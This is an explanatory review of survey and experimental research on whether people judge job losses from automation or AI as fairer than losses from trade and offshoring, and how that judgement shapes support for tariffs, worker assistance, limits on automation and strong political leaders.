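# Perceived Fairness of AI Job Displacement and Its Effect on Political Backlash and Regulation

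## What does it mean to call a job loss unfair?

Displacement is the loss of a job because a machine, an AI system or workers elsewhere now do the work. Perceived fairness is people's judgement of whether that loss, or the decision behind it, was fair, regardless of its effect on the economy. Economists, psychologists and political scientists study the two together because this judgement seems to affect whether people want government to do nothing, help those out of work or try to stop the loss. Most of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from foreign trade, including offshoring, in which a firm moves work to another country. It is not yet clear whether the public will judge AI as it judged factory robots.

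### The trade and technology puzzle

On most estimates, technology has eliminated more factory jobs in the United States than trade has, but trade has been a much bigger political issue. Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) point out in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* that changes in technology and domestic demand matter far more than imports, even within manufacturing, and that neither meets much political opposition. They cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that competition from China accounts for 10 per cent of American manufacturing job loss in the 2000s, or nearly 20 per cent at most if indirect effects are included. *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag* (2014), a summary of that research by the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that manufacturing employment fell from 17.2 million in 1999 to 11.4 million in 2011. Ten per cent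 of that decline is a little under 600,000 jobs.

Economists dispute these numbers from both sides. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) puts the Chinese share at about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, or 1.5 to 2 million jobs. An earlier paper by the same three economists, *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), attributes to Chinese competition 55 per cent of the fall in manufacturing jobs as a share of the population from 2000 to 2019. *You Autor Know* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists reworkings of the data that reduce the estimated effect, several of them by more than half. It also argues that comparing hard-hit places with other places cannot yield a national total.

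If Chinese competition caused more than half of the decline, it was the largest cause, and trade's prominence in politics needs less explaining. If the critics are right, that prominence is more puzzling, because losses that small could hardly have produced a populist backlash on their own, as the AEI article itself notes. Automation did not cause all of the losses that trade leaves unexplained, since plants also close when customers stop wanting their products.

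In a survey experiment, Di Tella and Rodrik showed Americans news stories that gave different causes for the same plant closure. The trade stories raised support for import protection two to three times as much as the stories about technology or weak demand. The damage to the local labour market was identical in every story, so its size cannot explain the gap. Respondents were reacting to the cause, possibly because they thought some causes less fair than others.

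### Three judgements, and fear

"Unfair" is a loose word in a survey answer, and researchers have measured at least three different things under it.

Respondents may mean that the worker did not deserve to lose the job. Werfel, Witko and Heinrich (2022), in *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, asked a nationally representative American sample about a hypothetical worker who had lost a job to technology, a foreign worker or a domestic worker, with the cause assigned at random. Respondents blamed workers less for losing jobs to technology or foreigners than for losing them to other Americans, and the amount of blame helped to explain their support for unemployment benefits. Since respondents were more lenient in both the technology and foreign-worker cases, judgments about whether workers deserve to lose their jobs are unlikely on their own to explain why trade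 provokes people more than technology does.

People may also call a job loss unfair because they think the firm was not justified in causing it. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022), Americans who read a story about automation did not regard it as particularly unfair to workers, thought firms were justified in automating, and did not ask for more government intervention. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, and found that telling people about automation's benefits made a firm's decision seem fairer to them but did not change the policies they wanted.

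A third possibility is that people think the gains from automation are unfairly shared, even when they don't object to any particular layoff. Jeffrey (2021), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, tested this with a political text. According to a summary by the Institute for the Future of Work, *Automation and the future of work*, the text argued that the rich benefit from automation at the expense of workers. Respondents who came to see the resulting inequality as unfair gave more support to several redistributive policies.

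One person can hold any mixture of these views. If a bank replaces its tellers with software, a customer may think that the tellers did nothing wrong, that the bank made a reasonable decision, and that the shareholders should not have kept all the savings. The studies above only partly support the seemingly natural expectation that people will want unemployment pay for workers they consider blameless, restrictions on job cuts they consider unjustified, and taxes on gains they consider undeserved.

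The way a firm carries out a layoff can also affect whether people see it as fair. In *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, Fehr and Wu (2026) distinguish the fairness of an outcome from the fairness of the procedure that led to it, which includes whether people had a say, whether the rules were applied consistently, and whether anyone gave an adequate explanation. People can accept the reason for a layoff and still find the procedure unfair. Fehr and Wu list as an open question when a fair procedure makes layoffs acceptable and when the loss is too severe for procedure to help.

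Fearing job loss is different from thinking it unfair. Fear is an expectation about what will happen, and people can have it without any view on who is in the wrong. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) found that a majority of its American and German respondents saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while only a quarter worried about their own prospects. An accountant may fear being replaced by software and still think her employer is entitled to buy it. A pensioner with no job to lose may still think a laid-off neighbour blameless, and someone who profits from automation may think he received too much of the profit.

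In Jeffrey's experiment, support for redistribution stayed level or fell as respondents felt more vulnerable to automation, but rose when they saw the inequality as unfair. The rhetoric that produced the rise may also have stirred up anger at the rich, so the experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of fairness. Still, the result is evidence against using worry about automation as a proxy for a sense of injustice.

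### Dual entitlement

The classic account of when people call a firm's conduct unfair comes from *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986). The researchers telephoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver and read them short stories about invented firms. Respondents rated each firm's action as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair, and the researchers then grouped these ratings as "acceptable" or "unfair". Many of the stories came in pairs, and nobody heard both stories in a pair.

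In one pair of survey questions, a small photocopying shop has a single employee, who has worked there for six months and earns $9 an hour. The shop is doing fine, but a factory in the area closes, unemployment rises, and other small shops start hiring reliable workers for similar jobs at $7. When the owner cut the employee's wage to $7, 83 per cent of respondents called it unfair. When the employee left and the owner hired a replacement at $7, 73 per cent found it acceptable. The shop pays $7 for the same work in both versions, but only the wage cut takes away pay that an employee already had.

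Kahneman and colleagues call the principle dual entitlement. Workers and customers are entitled to the terms they are used to, which the researchers call the reference transaction, and the firm is entitled to its usual profit. A firm may not raise its profit by taking away those terms. If something threatens its profit, though, it may protect itself at the expense of workers or customers, and people do not expect it to share the loss. When asked about a company in an area of severe unemployment, 77 per cent of respondents thought a 5 per cent wage cut was unfair if the company was making money, while 68 per cent accepted the same cut if it was losing money.

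None of these questions involved a machine, and most were about pay. The one closest to displacement concerns Mr Green, a gardener who pays two workers $7 an hour and learns that equally competent people would do the job for $6. An open question asked what it would be fair for him to do. If business was poor, 67 per cent mentioned replacing his workers or bargaining their pay down, compared with 25 per cent if it was good. If the principle extends to automation, people should give a struggling firm more latitude than a thriving one, and leaving posts empty as workers retire should seem fairer than dismissing staff.

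In other respects, the principle is harder to extend to automation. People let firms keep a good part of any saving. For example, 53 per cent thought it acceptable for a table factory to hold its price when materials became cheaper, and in an earlier study by the same researchers it made no reliable difference whether a saving came from cheaper inputs or better efficiency. On that reasoning, a firm may keep what a new machine saves. But when a machine replaces workers, the saving comes out of their wages, which looks like the gain at another's expense that the principle forbids. It also matters whether workers are entitled to the job or only to the pay that goes with it. In another scenario, a house painter switches to landscaping, where the going wage is lower, and cuts his assistants' pay from $9 to $7, which 63 per cent found acceptable. A firm that automates could argue that it has also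 changed its line of work.

Kahneman and colleagues expected disputes about fairness wherever people can appeal to more than one reference transaction. They also stressed that people judge fairness against a reference transaction because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just. Terms that seem unfair at first can become the standard by which people judge the next change.

### Broken rules and unequal results

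Dual entitlement concerns what a firm owes the people it deals with, and it does little to explain why the same loss should look worse when the cause is foreign. In *Populism and the Economics of Globalization*, Rodrik (2017) grants that foreigners make convenient scapegoats. But he also argues that trade sometimes allows forms of competition that a country has ruled out at home, and that people object to this more than to the resulting inequality.

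He makes the case with a thought experiment. Harry and John own competing firms, and in every version Harry wins and John and his employees lose their jobs. In the first version, Harry works hard, invests and comes up with new techniques. In the second, he finds a cheaper or better supplier in Germany. In the third, he outsources to a supplier in Bangladesh whose employees work twelve-hour shifts in hazardous conditions. In the fourth, he brings Bangladeshi workers to the United States on temporary contracts and employs them in conditions that violate American labour, environmental and safety laws.

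Harry might take business from John by adopting new techniques, buying from a German supplier or moving work to a hazardous factory abroad. In purely economic terms these cases are the same, because some people lose, others gain and the economy as a whole gains. Yet Rodrik writes that few people mind the new techniques or the German supplier, while the hazardous factory troubles them because John now has to compete under ground rules that his own country prohibits. Rodrik borrows the philosopher Michael Walzer's term "blocked exchange" for transactions that law or moral stigma prevents. Offshoring can let a firm buy abroad what it may not buy at home. On this account, a labour-saving machine arouses less anger because it would normally count as one of Harry's new techniques.

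Rodrik's argument rests on what he thinks most audiences believe, and the survey evidence for it is mixed. He cites research showing that supporters of "fair trade" only partly overlap with people who oppose trade to save jobs, which suggests that the concern about rules is genuine. But when he and Di Tella later added labour abuses to a story about offshoring, demand for protection rose among supporters of Hillary Clinton and fell among supporters of Donald Trump. If broken rules were the main grievance, demand should have risen in both groups.

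For the claim about inequality, Rodrik relies on an argument published in 2017 by the psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom. People tend to prefer equal shares in small groups, but when researchers ask them to describe the ideal distribution for their whole country, they choose an unequal one. The psychologists concluded that economic unfairness bothers people, rather than inequality itself, and that the two are easy to confuse because they so often occur together. People accept that ability and effort bring different rewards, and Rodrik adds that they tolerate wide gaps as long as they believe in social mobility.

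*The immorality of too much money* (2025) describes a continuing disagreement about this and cites a 2014 Pew Research poll in which majorities in all 44 countries called the gap between rich and poor a big problem. The poll does not settle the matter, since respondents may have been objecting to how the rich got their money. If Starmans and her co-authors are right, a wave of automation could widen the income gap a good deal without much protest, provided people thought the winners had earned their gains.

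### How survey experiments work

To test such arguments, researchers need to vary the cause of a job loss while holding everything else constant. This is rarely possible with real layoffs, so survey experiments use invented ones. In a vignette experiment, researchers write several versions of a short story or news item, give each respondent one at random, and compare the answers. Because assignment is random, any systematic difference between the groups' answers must come from the text. There is usually also a control group; Di Tella and Rodrik's read about changes at the factory with no mention of job losses. A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Magistro and colleagues showed some of their respondents four tables each about a firm adopting new technology, randomly varying the product, its price, and the numbers and wages of high-skilled and low-skilled workers. Averaging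 over all the tables shows how much each feature matters with the others held constant.

These experiments record only what people say they support. A respondent who ticks "restrict imports" does not have to pay higher prices or go out to vote. Respondents read a single text once, without hearing a reply, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would survive months of news and party argument. Di Tella and Rodrik's respondents, paid a dollar each on an online task market, took 6.7 minutes on average to complete the entire survey, and were younger and better educated than the country as a whole. The cases are also invented, and most respondents judge them as bystanders. Fehr and Wu warn that people may give less weight to a principle they endorse as spectators once their own money is at stake. A small change in wording can also change more than the researchers intended. Replacing France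 with Cambodia as the place where the jobs went raised demand for import protection by six percentage points, but readers of the Cambodian version may have been thinking of low wages, poor working conditions or simply a less familiar country.

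## Does it matter whether a job is lost to trade or to a machine?

The cause of a job loss strongly affects how many people want import limits, but has a much smaller effect on how many want help for the workers. It is harder to tell whether people also object less to the machine itself than to trade, because the best-known experiment on the question, by Di Tella and Rodrik, did not let participants express objections to the machine.

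### One garment plant, six causes

In June and July 2018, Di Tella and Rodrik recruited about 6,300 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small tasks. They discarded the fastest tenth of the responses and those of 37 people who admitted to not paying full attention, which left 5,685. Each respondent read a short news item about a garment plant. In six of the seven versions, the plant faced closure, 900 jobs were at risk, and an employee of 18 years warned that many colleagues would end up unemployed and the rest would have to accept lower pay.

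The versions differed only in the explanation in the middle. The firm's spokesman attributed the closure to investment in automation, weaker demand, management failures, or global competition that had led the firm to outsource production to France or Cambodia. A sixth version added a sentence to the Cambodia story about unsafe working conditions and child labour in developing countries. The technology and trade stories all mentioned lower costs and higher productivity, so respondents read about these benefits whether the cause was automation or trade.

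Respondents then chose whether the government should do nothing, give financial assistance such as unemployment pay or training to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict garment imports, for example with tariffs. The table shows how many in every 1,000 would choose import limits, adjusted for age, education, politics and other characteristics.

| Story | Choosing import limits, per 1,000 people | Difference from the control group |
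|---|---|---|
| No job losses (control group) | 90 | |
| Management failures | 100 | +10 |
| Automation and new technology | 140 | +50 |
| Weaker demand | 150 | +60 |
| Production moves to France | 230 | +140 |
| Production moves to Cambodia | 290 | +200 |
| Production moves to Cambodia, with labour abuses | 290 | +200 |

Among people given a story with one of the three causes unrelated to trade, 130 in every 1,000 supported import limits, 40 more than in the control group. The increase over the control group was 140 for the French story and 200 for the Cambodian stories. Compared with the technology story alone, the move to France had nearly three times the effect and the move to Cambodia four times. These differences are rather larger than the two-to-threefold gap in the paper's summary.

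About 800 people read each story, so each share has a margin of error of plus or minus two to four percentage points. Chance can't easily explain the nine-point gap between the technology and France stories or the six-point gap between the France and Cambodia stories. Still, 71% of the people who read the Cambodia story chose something other than import limits, and most of them chose financial help for the workers.

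It is unclear why 50 more people per 1,000 wanted import limits after reading about automation. In that story the firm was moving the work to its other plants in the same country, so a tariff on foreign clothes would not obviously have helped Creekstown. Some respondents may see tariffs as a general way to protect domestic workers. Others may have chosen import limits because they wanted the government to do something stronger than pay benefits and saw no other stronger option on the list.

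### Help for the people laid off

Support for financial assistance was high from the start. In the control group, where nobody in the story lost a job, 70 per cent chose it, which left few people for any story to win over. To allow for this, Di Tella and Rodrik also report a persuasion rate, a measure that other economists developed to compare advertising and political campaigns:

persuasion rate = 100 × (share after the story − share in the control group) ÷ (1 − share in the control group)

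The persuasion rate is the percentage of people a story persuaded, among those who would not have chosen the policy anyway. Before any adjustment, 10 per cent of the control group and 31 per cent of those who read the Cambodian story chose import limits. The story therefore persuaded 21 of the remaining 90 in every 100, a rate of 23 per cent. The technology story moved people slightly more towards financial assistance, with a rate of 10 per cent, than towards import limits, with a rate of 7 per cent.

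For the Cambodian story, the rate for assistance was minus 23 per cent. This is weak evidence that people grow less generous to workers who lose out to foreigners, because respondents could pick only one answer. Compared with the control group, the share choosing "do nothing" fell by 13 points after the Cambodian story while the share choosing import limits rose by 20, so about seven points must have come from assistance. Respondents who chose import limits over assistance may have wanted both.

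Bad management was the only cause that raised support for assistance by a statistically significant amount. The three non-trade stories raised it by three to seven points, and the increase for technology was borderline significant. The management story barely changed support for import limits. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that respondents did not want to reward the people responsible, since a tariff helps the employer as well as the employees, while unemployment pay goes only to the workers.

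That explanation is plausible, although the management story also mentioned automation. After describing the failures, the spokesman said that the firm had been investing in automation and other new technologies, in the same words as in the technology story. Comparing the two stories hints that when people can blame a firm for the situation that led it to automate, fewer of them want to protect the industry and more want to pay the workers. This evidence is only tentative because the stories differed in other ways too, including the management story's omission of the remark about lower costs.

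People can also blame the worker, and the pattern is similar for trade and technology. In *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, respondents blamed workers less for losing their jobs to either one than for losing them to other Americans. This is likely because people suspect that someone who took a job in the same labour market was better at it, but don't expect a clerk to work faster than software or a machinist to live on a Cambodian wage.

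The evidence that blame in turn affects support for unemployment benefits is weaker. The researchers randomised the cause of the job loss, so the cause must have produced the difference in blame, but they did not randomise blame itself. People with a generous outlook might both excuse the worker and favour benefits, so the two answers could be correlated even if neither affected the other.

Blame of this kind is unlikely to have played much part in Creekstown, where the whole plant was closing and no worker was singled out. Di Tella and Rodrik did not ask whether respondents thought the closure was unfair. They infer from the answers that people have preferences about how a loss happens as well as how large it is, and they suggest that later research examine the "procedural fairness frames" behind those preferences.

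### Trump and Clinton supporters

The trade stories raised support for import limits much more among respondents who said they had supported Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential election than among those who said they had supported Hillary Clinton. The average increase was 33 percentage points among Trump's supporters, from 17 per cent in the control group, and 9 points among Clinton's, from 7 per cent. The difference is smaller in relative terms, since support roughly tripled among Trump's supporters and somewhat more than doubled among Clinton's.

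After the Cambodian story, 56 per cent of Trump's supporters favoured import limits. No other version produced a majority for limits in any political group. After the technology story the figure was 25 per cent, an increase of eight points that was only weakly distinguishable from chance. Clinton's supporters hardly reacted to the technology story, going from 7 to 8 per cent, but 14 per cent of them wanted import limits after the French story and 16 per cent after the Cambodian one. Both groups therefore treated trade and machines differently, and Trump's supporters, who were the most willing to restrict imports, also distinguished most sharply between the two.

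People in the centre are a partial exception. Among those who leaned towards Clinton, 16 per cent chose import limits whether they read the technology story or the French one. Only about 200 of them read each story, so either figure could easily be off by five points, but the result is a reason not to assume that every kind of voter responds differently to losing jobs to a machine than to a factory in France.

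Clinton supporters who had read a trade story were as protectionist as Trump supporters who had not read about job losses. Di Tella and Rodrik take this as a sign that a political campaign could easily change people's views by supplying the right story. The finding shows that party did not fix people's opinions on tariffs. It is weaker evidence about campaigns, because voters in a campaign also hear the other side's stories and have time to forget what they heard.

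The two camps reacted in opposite directions to the sentence about labour abuses, but the changes were small, with a rise of two or three points among Clinton supporters and a fall of four to six among Trump supporters. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the difference between them just missed the loosest conventional threshold for significance. The case against Rodrik's argument about broken rules is therefore weaker than the opposite movements suggest. Respondents may also have already assumed that conditions in Cambodian factories were poor, in which case the sentence gave them no new information.

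A trade story also raised support for import limits more among people without a postgraduate degree (about 20 points) than among people with one (8 points, an increase that could be due to chance). People with postgraduate degrees made up 18 per cent of the sample but 10 per cent of American adults in a large census survey, so the national reaction to trade was probably somewhat stronger than the sample's.

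### What respondents could not choose

The experiment has two weaknesses for comparing trade with machines. The first is its control group, which read that the plant had replaced old technologies and changed its management practices while keeping up production. An employee complained only that the firm had not explained the changes properly. Any difference between this group and the others therefore combines the effect of a closure with the effect of its cause. Di Tella and Rodrik had no group that read about a closure with no cause given, so their data cannot show how much of the 50-person increase after the technology story came from the machines and how much from the loss of nine hundred jobs.

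Comparing one closure story with another avoids this problem because the closure is the same in each. The gap between the technology and France stories is therefore more informative than the gap between either story and the control group.

The list of answers is the more serious weakness. Respondents who thought the firm should not have outsourced the work could choose a tariff, which acts directly on outsourcing because the clothes come back into the country as imports. Those who thought the firm should not have automated had no equivalent option. They could choose no action, financial assistance for the workers or a tariff on foreign garments, none of which would stop the firm from automating. The figures for assistance may therefore include some people who opposed automation, even though their answers look like acceptance of it.

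Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, tested whether the cause of job loss matters by presenting 3,154 Americans with a remedy for each cause in September and October 2020. Everyone read an article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. Depending on the version, either the jobs moved to other American states or overseas, or the plant automated them with technology developed by American or foreign firms. The version with American technology included a picture of the headquarters of Cisco, an American technology company, and the version with foreign technology included one of the headquarters of Alibaba, a Chinese company.

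Respondents then used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their agreement with higher unemployment benefits, higher tariffs on imported cars, and regulations limiting a company's ability to replace workers with automation. They all saw all three proposals, whichever article they had read, and could support one without giving up another.

This survey mostly did not find the large body of opposition to machines that the missing answer in the Creekstown survey could have hidden. The researchers added up the three ratings, for a maximum of 300, and used the move to another American state as their baseline, which scored about 182. Automation with American technology scored two points lower and automation with foreign technology one point lower, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Only the move overseas raised the total, by nearly ten points.

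The researchers also calculated what share of each person's total went to each proposal. People who read that American technology had replaced the workers gave 28.2 per cent to regulations limiting automation, the lowest share for any of the four articles. The share was 29.4 per cent among those who read that the jobs had gone to another state, 29.8 per cent among those who read that they had gone overseas, and 30.5 per cent among those who read that foreign technology had replaced the workers.

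The differences are small and a matter of emphasis. A 28 per cent share of a total of about 180 is a rating of roughly 50 out of 100, so respondents were, on average, neither for nor against limits on automation. Two features of the survey may have muted their reactions. At the end, only 63 per cent identified the main cause of the layoffs from a list of four, and people who missed the cause can't have been responding to it. The survey also took place in the first year of the pandemic, when many people were thinking about unemployment benefits, which may have raised the share for benefits across the board.

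Other surveys are consistent with Chaudoin and Mangini's. Ladreit's respondents did not ask for more intervention after reading about automation, and Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, argues that people who feel threatened by technology turn to policies against outsiders instead. The answer choices therefore probably do not fully explain the gap in the Creekstown experiment.

Chaudoin and Mangini's results also raise doubts about whether the contrast is really between trade and machines. In Di Tella and Rodrik's stories about Creekstown, work lost to technology stayed in other American plants, while work lost to trade went abroad. The stories therefore differed both in what replaced the workers and in which country gained. When Chaudoin and Mangini varied these separately, respondents reacted no more strongly to a move to another American state than to a robot. Limits on automation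 gained 2.3 points of share when the technology came from Europe or Asia, the largest shift for that policy. Respondents may have been reacting to foreignness at least as much as to trade.

### Preventing the layoffs, and by what kind of leader

A survey can also avoid the problem of the list by naming no policy. In *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025) asked about 3,500 Americans to imagine that a company in their area was laying off 1,000 employees. Each respondent was randomly told that the company was moving its production abroad, replacing human workers with new technology, or going bankrupt. Bankruptcy was the comparison, so unlike in Creekstown, every respondent was thinking about job losses.

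The researchers first asked respondents how far they agreed, from 0 to 10, that it is political leaders' role to prevent such layoffs. Compared with bankruptcy, automation raised agreement by 0.85 points and offshoring by 1.42. Both effects, and the difference between them, were far larger than chance would produce. In terms of likelihood, offshoring made respondents 14 percentage points more likely to want political action, and automation made them nine points more likely.

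In the Creekstown experiment, losing jobs to a machine had between a quarter and just over a third of the effect of moving them abroad on demand for import limits. With the broader question, the effect of automation is 60 per cent of that of offshoring. The two figures come from different samples and comparison groups, so the exact ratios don't mean much, but the direction fits the idea that offering only trade remedies understates concern about machines. Baccini and colleagues ran their survey between December 2021 and January 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and they point out that the demand for intervention against technology therefore predates the recent advances in AI.

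It is not obvious how to reconcile this with the lukewarm support for limits on automation in Michigan. People may want politicians to prevent the layoffs but dislike the most direct way of doing so. Respondents could take "prevent" to mean any measure they approved of, such as retraining, a subsidy to keep the plant open or a conversation with the chief executive. A regulation that forbids a company to buy machines is much more specific, and its costs are easier to picture. The comparison with bankruptcy may also have inflated both effects, since a company with no money left is the employer that politicians can least expect to keep its staff.

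In the second part of the survey, respondents rated five descriptions of politicians from 0 to 10 on how good each would be at preventing such layoffs. Two descriptions, "a politician who listens to the people" and "a political outsider", formed a measure of populism. The other three formed a measure of authoritarian traits: a politician who does not feel constrained by the rules to serve people's needs, one who understands that force is sometimes necessary to bring about positive change, and one who does whatever it takes for local constituents even if it upsets other people in the country.

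Neither offshoring nor automation had a detectable effect on the populism score, which rose by less than 0.07 points in both cases. The score may have had little room to rise, because the average after the bankruptcy story was already 6.3, and "listens to the people" alone scored 7.7. Automation also had no detectable effect on the authoritarian measure (0.06 points), but offshoring raised it by 0.23 points, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Most of the increase came from the willingness to use force and to upset other people.

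An increase of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 10 is modest, equivalent to 23 people in every hundred moving up one point while the rest stay where they were. The unadjusted average scores were 5.01 after bankruptcy, 5.06 after automation and 5.23 after offshoring. Baccini and colleagues describe the effect as similar in size to the difference between people with a high school degree and college graduates. After they corrected for testing several outcomes at once, the effect was still statistically significant, but narrowly, with a p-value of 0.044 against the usual threshold of 0.05. They also tested fewer hypotheses than they had registered in advance.

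The meaning of the answers is also open to question. Respondents judged which leader would be most effective at stopping the layoffs, not which one they would want to live under or vote for. A person might think that only a bully could keep a factory from moving abroad and still prefer to lose the factory. The item about helping local constituents at others' expense describes many ordinary members of Congress. The title of McGill University's press release about the study, *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026), goes further than the evidence allows, since the survey recorded no votes.

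Party mattered less than in the Creekstown experiment. Baccini and colleagues found that the effects on leadership varied little between Republicans and Democrats, or between Trump voters and others. They also varied little with race, sex or education, and respondents' own economic vulnerability did not explain them. Tariffs were a signature Trump policy, so answers in the earlier survey may have reflected loyalty to him as well as a reaction to the closure, but nobody has tested the two formats on the same people.

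Baccini and colleagues offer three reasons why offshoring might make voters want harsher leaders when automation does not. Voters may believe that only drastic measures can keep a company from leaving. They may resent the foreign workers who gain from the move, whereas a robot has no nationality. Or they may want a strong leader because events seem beyond their control. The first and third reasons ought to apply to automation too, since stopping a company from automating is no easier than stopping it from moving abroad. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between the three explanations.

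## Why has automation drawn less opposition than trade?

Researchers have offered four main explanations, and more than one could be true. People may think automation is fairer than trade. They may feel that machines threaten other people's jobs but not their own. They may mind a job loss more when foreigners gain from it. Or they may not realise how many jobs automation has eliminated, and blame foreigners instead.

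### Do people think automation is fair?

In August and September 2022, Ladreit surveyed 2,977 Americans, recruited to match the population in age, sex, race, income, education and region. Everyone read a news article about a food manufacturer with more than 100,000 American workers that was laying off a fifth of them. One group read only that the company was restructuring. Another read that new technologies had made production more efficient and that the company would therefore automate part of it. A third group read the automation article after learning that the American government ranked among the most effective in the world. The results below exclude this third group unless noted.

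Unlike the Creekstown control group, the restructuring group read about layoffs, so any difference between it and the group that also read about machines comes from the mention of machines.

Mentioning machines hardly changed how respondents rated policies. They rated six policies on a five-point scale, and Ladreit combined these into three pairs: retraining and financial assistance; taxation and regulation of firms; and tariffs and limits on immigration. No pair moved by more than about 0.03 standard deviations (one standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average). The sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.13, so the result rules out a strong reaction but not a weak one.

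The two groups then gave almost identical ratings of how fair it was for these workers to lose their jobs. Respondents also chose between saying that businesses are justified in replacing humans with robots and computers if they get better work at lower cost, and saying that there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace, even then. Among those who had read no cause for the layoffs, 35.7 per cent chose "justified". Reading about automation raised that share by 4.2 percentage points, which was just statistically significant by the usual test.

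Ladreit concludes that fairness helps explain the lack of backlash against automation, but the figures support a weaker claim. About 60 per cent of the people who had just read about the machines still preferred limits, and more than 80 per cent of the comparison group thought that firms should probably or definitely be responsible for helping the workers. Many respondents seem to have thought that a firm could replace people with machines but would owe them something if it did.

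The experiment also had no version in which trade caused the layoffs, so it can't show whether people think layoffs caused by automation are fairer than layoffs caused by offshoring. The results show only that people think a layoff caused by machines is about as unfair as one with no stated cause. Respondents who were given no cause may also have guessed one. The company said it was making "adjustments to keep its plants competitive", which some could easily have taken to mean automation.

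Over 60 per cent of respondents agreed that economic differences between rich and poor in the United States are unfair. These respondents supported retraining, financial assistance, taxes on firms and regulation more than others did, but mentioning machines did not increase their support further. Their sense of injustice seems to have been about the economy as a whole more than about automation in particular.

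Among respondents without a college degree, reading about automation raised support for higher taxes on firms by 0.16 standard deviations, while support among graduates fell slightly. This would be expected if people without degrees thought automation threatened workers like them. However, Ladreit tested many subgroups, so the difference may be due to chance.

Other evidence also suggests that people view technology favourably. *Misattributed blame?* (Wu, 2021) cites a 2011 survey in which only 6.9 per cent of Americans thought that more emphasis on developing technology would be bad. Wu points out that few people would give up a personal computer for a shared typist, even to save the typist's occupation. Cheaper goods may add to this goodwill.

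Organised labour has often taken a similar view. In a 1983 report cited by Wu, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the United States Congress, described "willing acceptance" as the most common response of unions to new technology. When unions did object, their opposition tended to disappear once their leaders were convinced that members would not suffer or would be properly compensated. Because this acceptance was conditional, it is weak evidence of what unions would do if they expected large losses and no compensation.

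The main limits of all this evidence are its age and subject. Ladreit's respondents judged machines in a food factory, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They may not have been thinking of customer service agents or translators.

### Do people feel that their own jobs are safe?

People who expect machines to take many jobs often expect to keep their own. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey cited by Wu, two-thirds of Americans expected machines to do much of the work humans do within fifty years, but four-fifths thought their own jobs would still exist. Arntz and colleagues found a similar contrast in the United States and Germany. Psychologists call this unrealistic optimism, and it extends far beyond work. In a 1980 study, American college students thought they were about 50 per cent more likely than their peers to get a job after graduating.

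Ladreit's experiment weakly supports the same conclusion. Reading about automation made respondents rate the effect of new technologies on American workers slightly worse, by 0.08 standard deviations. Their rating of the effect on their own job or career fell by 0.03, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two declines is too small to rely on heavily.

Giving people facts about automation does not necessarily change the policies they want either. The political scientist Baobao Zhang told people about potential job losses from automation to see whether their views on immigration and trade would change. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people in three studies kept their views even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs. Ladreit adds that the information corrected respondents' beliefs about the threat to American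 jobs but did not change their preferences on redistribution, trade or immigration.

Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found that people do react when automation threatens their own jobs. In March and April 2022 they surveyed 4,284 American workers and jobseekers aged 24 to 54. They asked each person to estimate, from 0 to 100 per cent, their chance of losing their job or failing to find one within ten years because of automation, robots and artificial intelligence. They then showed half the respondents an estimate of the risk in their own occupation next to the figure they had given, and showed the other half nothing.

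The estimates were not forecasts but averages of what workers in each occupation had guessed in an earlier survey. Some respondents, however, read that the number came from expert economists at Oxford, and others that it came from people like them. For the experiment, the numbers only had to shock some people and relieve others, depending on what they had believed beforehand; they did not have to be accurate. About 55 per cent saw a number higher than their own guess.

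The gap between people's estimates of their own risk and the estimates they were shown affected their support for redistribution. The largest possible gap, 100 percentage points, would raise support by 0.22 standard deviations on a measure combining taxes, unemployment benefits and a basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Seeing an estimate added about 0.06, whatever the gap. So if a clerk put her own risk at 20 per cent and then learned that other clerks put theirs at 45, her support would rise by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation.

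People who received bad news, a figure at least 50 points above their own, wanted an average income tax about four percentage points higher than people who saw nothing, and were about nine points more likely to say they would join or stay in a union. Their preferred basic income roughly doubled, although part of that rise may come from people who had wanted none. Good news made little difference to most of these answers, and neither kind of news made people more inclined to retrain or change occupation.

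These effects are real but much smaller than the raw link between fear and politics would suggest. Among respondents who saw no estimate, those who felt no risk favoured an average income tax below 15 per cent, while those who felt certain to lose their jobs favoured one of about a third. Even a very large shock changed the preferred tax rate by only a fraction of that gap. Either respondents only partly believed the estimate they saw, or frightened workers differ from confident ones in many other ways that also affect their views on taxes.

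Golin and Rauh offer a plausible explanation for why their findings differ from Ladreit's, which is that readers learn nothing about their own occupations from a story about a food company. Zhang's result is harder to explain this way because, according to Ladreit, Zhang did tell people about their own chances. Golin and Rauh describe Zhang's study as inconclusive on policy preferences, so it may have missed a small effect.

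It is also unclear whether workers felt especially safe. Golin and Rauh's respondents put their own risk from automation at 35 per cent on average, and 38 per cent of them put it above half. Those under 40 in the top tenth of earners put it at nearly 50 per cent. If that many people already felt exposed in 2022, a general sense of safety cannot fully explain why automation has drawn less opposition than trade.

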